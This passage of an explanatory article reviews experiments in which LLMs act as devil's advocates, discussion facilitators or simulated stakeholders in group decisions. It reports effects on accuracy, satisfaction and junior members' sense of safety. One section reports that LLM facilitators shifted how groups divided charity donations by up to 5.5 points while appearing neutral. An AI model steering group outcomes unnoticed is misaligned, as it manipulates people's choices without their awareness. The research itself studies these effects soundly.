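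This gain appeared mainly on familiar cases, which was not where the researchers most wanted it. None of the advocates significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong (over-reliance). The static advocate that argued against RiskComp may have made groups slightly more willing to follow it when it was right, mostly on unfamiliar cases, but this effect was not quite significant (p = 0.062). Chiang and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 had access only to RiskComp's predictions. It had no information about the missing training data, so it couldn't flag the predictions that deserved the most suspicion.

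Arguing against the group's majority made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 was not persuasive enough, or that its challenges discouraged people from talking, since these discussions were shorter than the ones in which it challenged RiskComp. Another possible explanation is that groups' first predictions were right more often than RiskComp's, so a larger share of the objections to them were wrong. Only 17 groups had the interactive version of this advocate, too few to rule out a small benefit.

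The groups that performed best rated their own performance lowest. On a five-point scale, members of groups with the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp rated their performance at 4.11, compared with 4.42 in groups with the static one. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups without an advocate. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the groups uncomfortable. If a company chose between these advocates by surveying its staff, it would probably reject the only one that improved accuracy.

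The transcripts leave some doubt about whether opposition produced the gain. Groups with this advocate wrote about 200 more words than groups without one, and the longer discussion alone may have helped them. Interactive advocates also invited quiet members to speak and corrected misreadings, as when one pointed out that a 21-year-old defendant was not a juvenile. A chairperson can do both without taking a side. At other times, GPT-3.5 repeated itself or asked for facts that nobody had, and participants made fun of it.

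### One junior against three seniors

Later experiments used a stronger model, GPT-4o, and looked at the problem of some members having power over another, which RiskComp's groups didn't have. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put 48 people in South Korea into 12 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers promised each senior a 20,000 won gift card and each junior a 15,000 won one, and told the seniors they could award the junior another 5,000. In the end everyone received the same amount.

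The groups discussed which employee to promote and which contractor to hire. The seniors' instructions stressed stability, while the junior's stressed making an impression with a bold choice, so the junior usually began as the only one with their view. Each group discussed one decision without AI and the other with GPT-4o, which posted a gentle counterargument about every eight messages, usually as a question.

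The counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and raised satisfaction with the discussion and the outcome, particularly among juniors. This may be because the junior no longer looked like the only person causing trouble. Nemeth says in the Behavioral Scientist interview that a majority is powerful because it is unanimous, and that a single challenger frees other people to disagree even if the challenger is wrong, so an AI may break the unanimity without convincing anyone.

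Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, extended the design to 96 people in 24 groups. Half the groups again got counterarguments from GPT-4o. In the other half, the junior could also send a private message to the AI, which rephrased it and posted it as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, and because the AI kept posting its own objections, they couldn't tell which ones came from the junior. The researchers expected this to make juniors feel safer.

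| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors with the private channel felt less safe than juniors without any AI. Interviews suggest this was partly because seniors often ignored the AI's messages. One senior said that they carried less weight because the AI wasn't a person. A junior lost nothing when seniors ignored an objection the AI had generated, but when she had sent the objection herself, she watched the group dismiss her own view and couldn't defend it without revealing that it was hers. She also had to follow the public discussion while writing private messages, and then wait up to eight turns for the AI to post them.

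The seniors' reaction is some evidence against the idea that people judge an argument the same way whether a person or an AI makes it, as they did with the labelled policy messages. People in a group can answer each other and ignore the AI, while someone reading a single message alone has nothing else to attend to.

These ratings come from few people, only 12 juniors for each of the two AI columns. The half of the later experiment that tested counterarguments alone matches the earlier experiment in size and design, so it may be unwise to count the two as independent confirmation.

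The AI's effect on decisions is much less encouraging than its effect on mood. Groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time, and most still converged on the seniors' preference when the AI took part. One junior said that if the outcome was going to be the same, it would be better to decide without the AI. The decisions had no correct answers, and Lee and colleagues measured their quality by asking the people who made them. A junior who is more satisfied with a decision that went against her may have had a fairer hearing or may just have found the outcome easier to accept.

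The interactive advocate against RiskComp seems to have improved decisions slightly and made people feel worse about their work, while GPT-4o's gentler questions made juniors feel better but didn't change most decisions. The tasks, models and participants all differed, so these results don't prove that better decisions require discomfort, but they do mean that satisfaction ratings can't be used to measure accuracy.

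### Helping a group talk without taking a side

An AI can also guide a discussion without opposing anyone. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups and asked them to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The full list of 30 facts favoured a city called Eldoron, but each person's share of the facts favoured another, Myloria. In some groups, GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds, encouraging members to share what they knew and keeping track of the pros and cons.

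Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator shared more information but did not make better decisions. They mentioned about three more facts than groups without a facilitator. All five members contributed at least one fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without a facilitator.

| Facilitation | Chose the best city | Would have chosen it by adding up the facts they mentioned |
|---|---|---|
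| None | 31% | 60% |
| One written reminder to share information | 21% | 48% |
| A human participant | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 63% |

The differences in the first column of figures were not statistically significant. The gap between the two columns is more informative, because most groups with GPT-4o had mentioned enough by the end of the discussion to identify Eldoron, but fewer than a quarter chose it. In a further analysis, facts about Myloria had almost twice as much influence on the choice as facts about Eldoron. This looks like confirmation bias, since everyone had arrived preferring Myloria.

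More information didn't fix the problem, which was how people weighed the information. A devil's advocate would at least have addressed that problem by having to argue against Myloria, and human devil's advocates did help with this type of task in *Uncovering hidden profiles*. Giving GPT-4o's successors that role in the choice between the three cities would be a good test of whether an AI can do the same.

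A facilitator may also be less neutral than it looks. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 879 people discuss, in groups of three, how to divide real donations totaling $7,200 between charities. One experiment compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. The other compared Gemini, instructed in two different ways, with no facilitator.

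Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but people preferred it and trusted the process more. Their main reason for preferring it was that it included everyone, although neither the transcripts nor the surveys showed that participation had become more equal. The facilitators also shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, and no one can say whether the new division was better or worse. An advantage of a devil's advocate is that people know which side it is arguing.

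### Objections on behalf of people who aren't there

People who work alone can use an AI to stand in for a group. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report potholes, graffiti and similar problems. After a first draft, the students spent about 15 minutes on one of three activities, then revised their ideas. Some simply reflected on their work. Some followed written prompts for thinking through conflicts between the people the website would affect. The rest received eight objections from GPT-4.1, each in the voice of someone such as an older resident or a city employee.

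This comes close to comparing reasons people think of themselves with reasons an AI supplies, which most chatbot experiments don't do. The researchers adapted the written prompts from the AI's instructions, so both groups used the same method and differed mainly in whether people or the AI came up with the reasons.

| Average per student | Reflected | Written prompts | AI objections |
|---|---|---|---|
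| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (1 to 7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Both the written prompts and the AI led to significantly more editing than reflection did, with no significant difference between the prompts and the AI. Only the AI group reported a significantly greater change in their thinking than the reflection group. The written prompts produced most of the extra editing without an AI, but with 15 people in each group, the experiment can't show that they are as good as an AI.

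The AI seemed to make objections easier to act on. One student had planned a chatbot that would resolve every question online. In response to GPT-4.1's objection that older residents might not use smartphones or computers, the student changed the plan to have the chatbot pass people to the city's call centre. Some students who followed the prompts got stuck instead. One said that imagining whether the various groups would approve had "brought all those ideas down".

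But Han and Martelaro counted changes and collected the students' own ratings. They did not have independent judges compare the designs, so an edit that weakened an idea counted as much as one that improved it. Several students felt more confident because their ideas had survived the AI's criticism. The researchers warn that such criticism is no substitute for asking residents, since GPT-4.1 can produce a complaint without any information about how many people share it. Authentic dissent would have provided some of that information.

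The students could also tell the AI which decisions they considered settled and where they wanted more criticism. Eleven of the 15 marked ideas that they didn't want it to criticise further. These included using a chatbot and using AI at all, and the students explained that the benefits would outweigh the risks or that good design could deal with the problems. They may have been right, but the second round of objections concentrated on the ideas they had left open.
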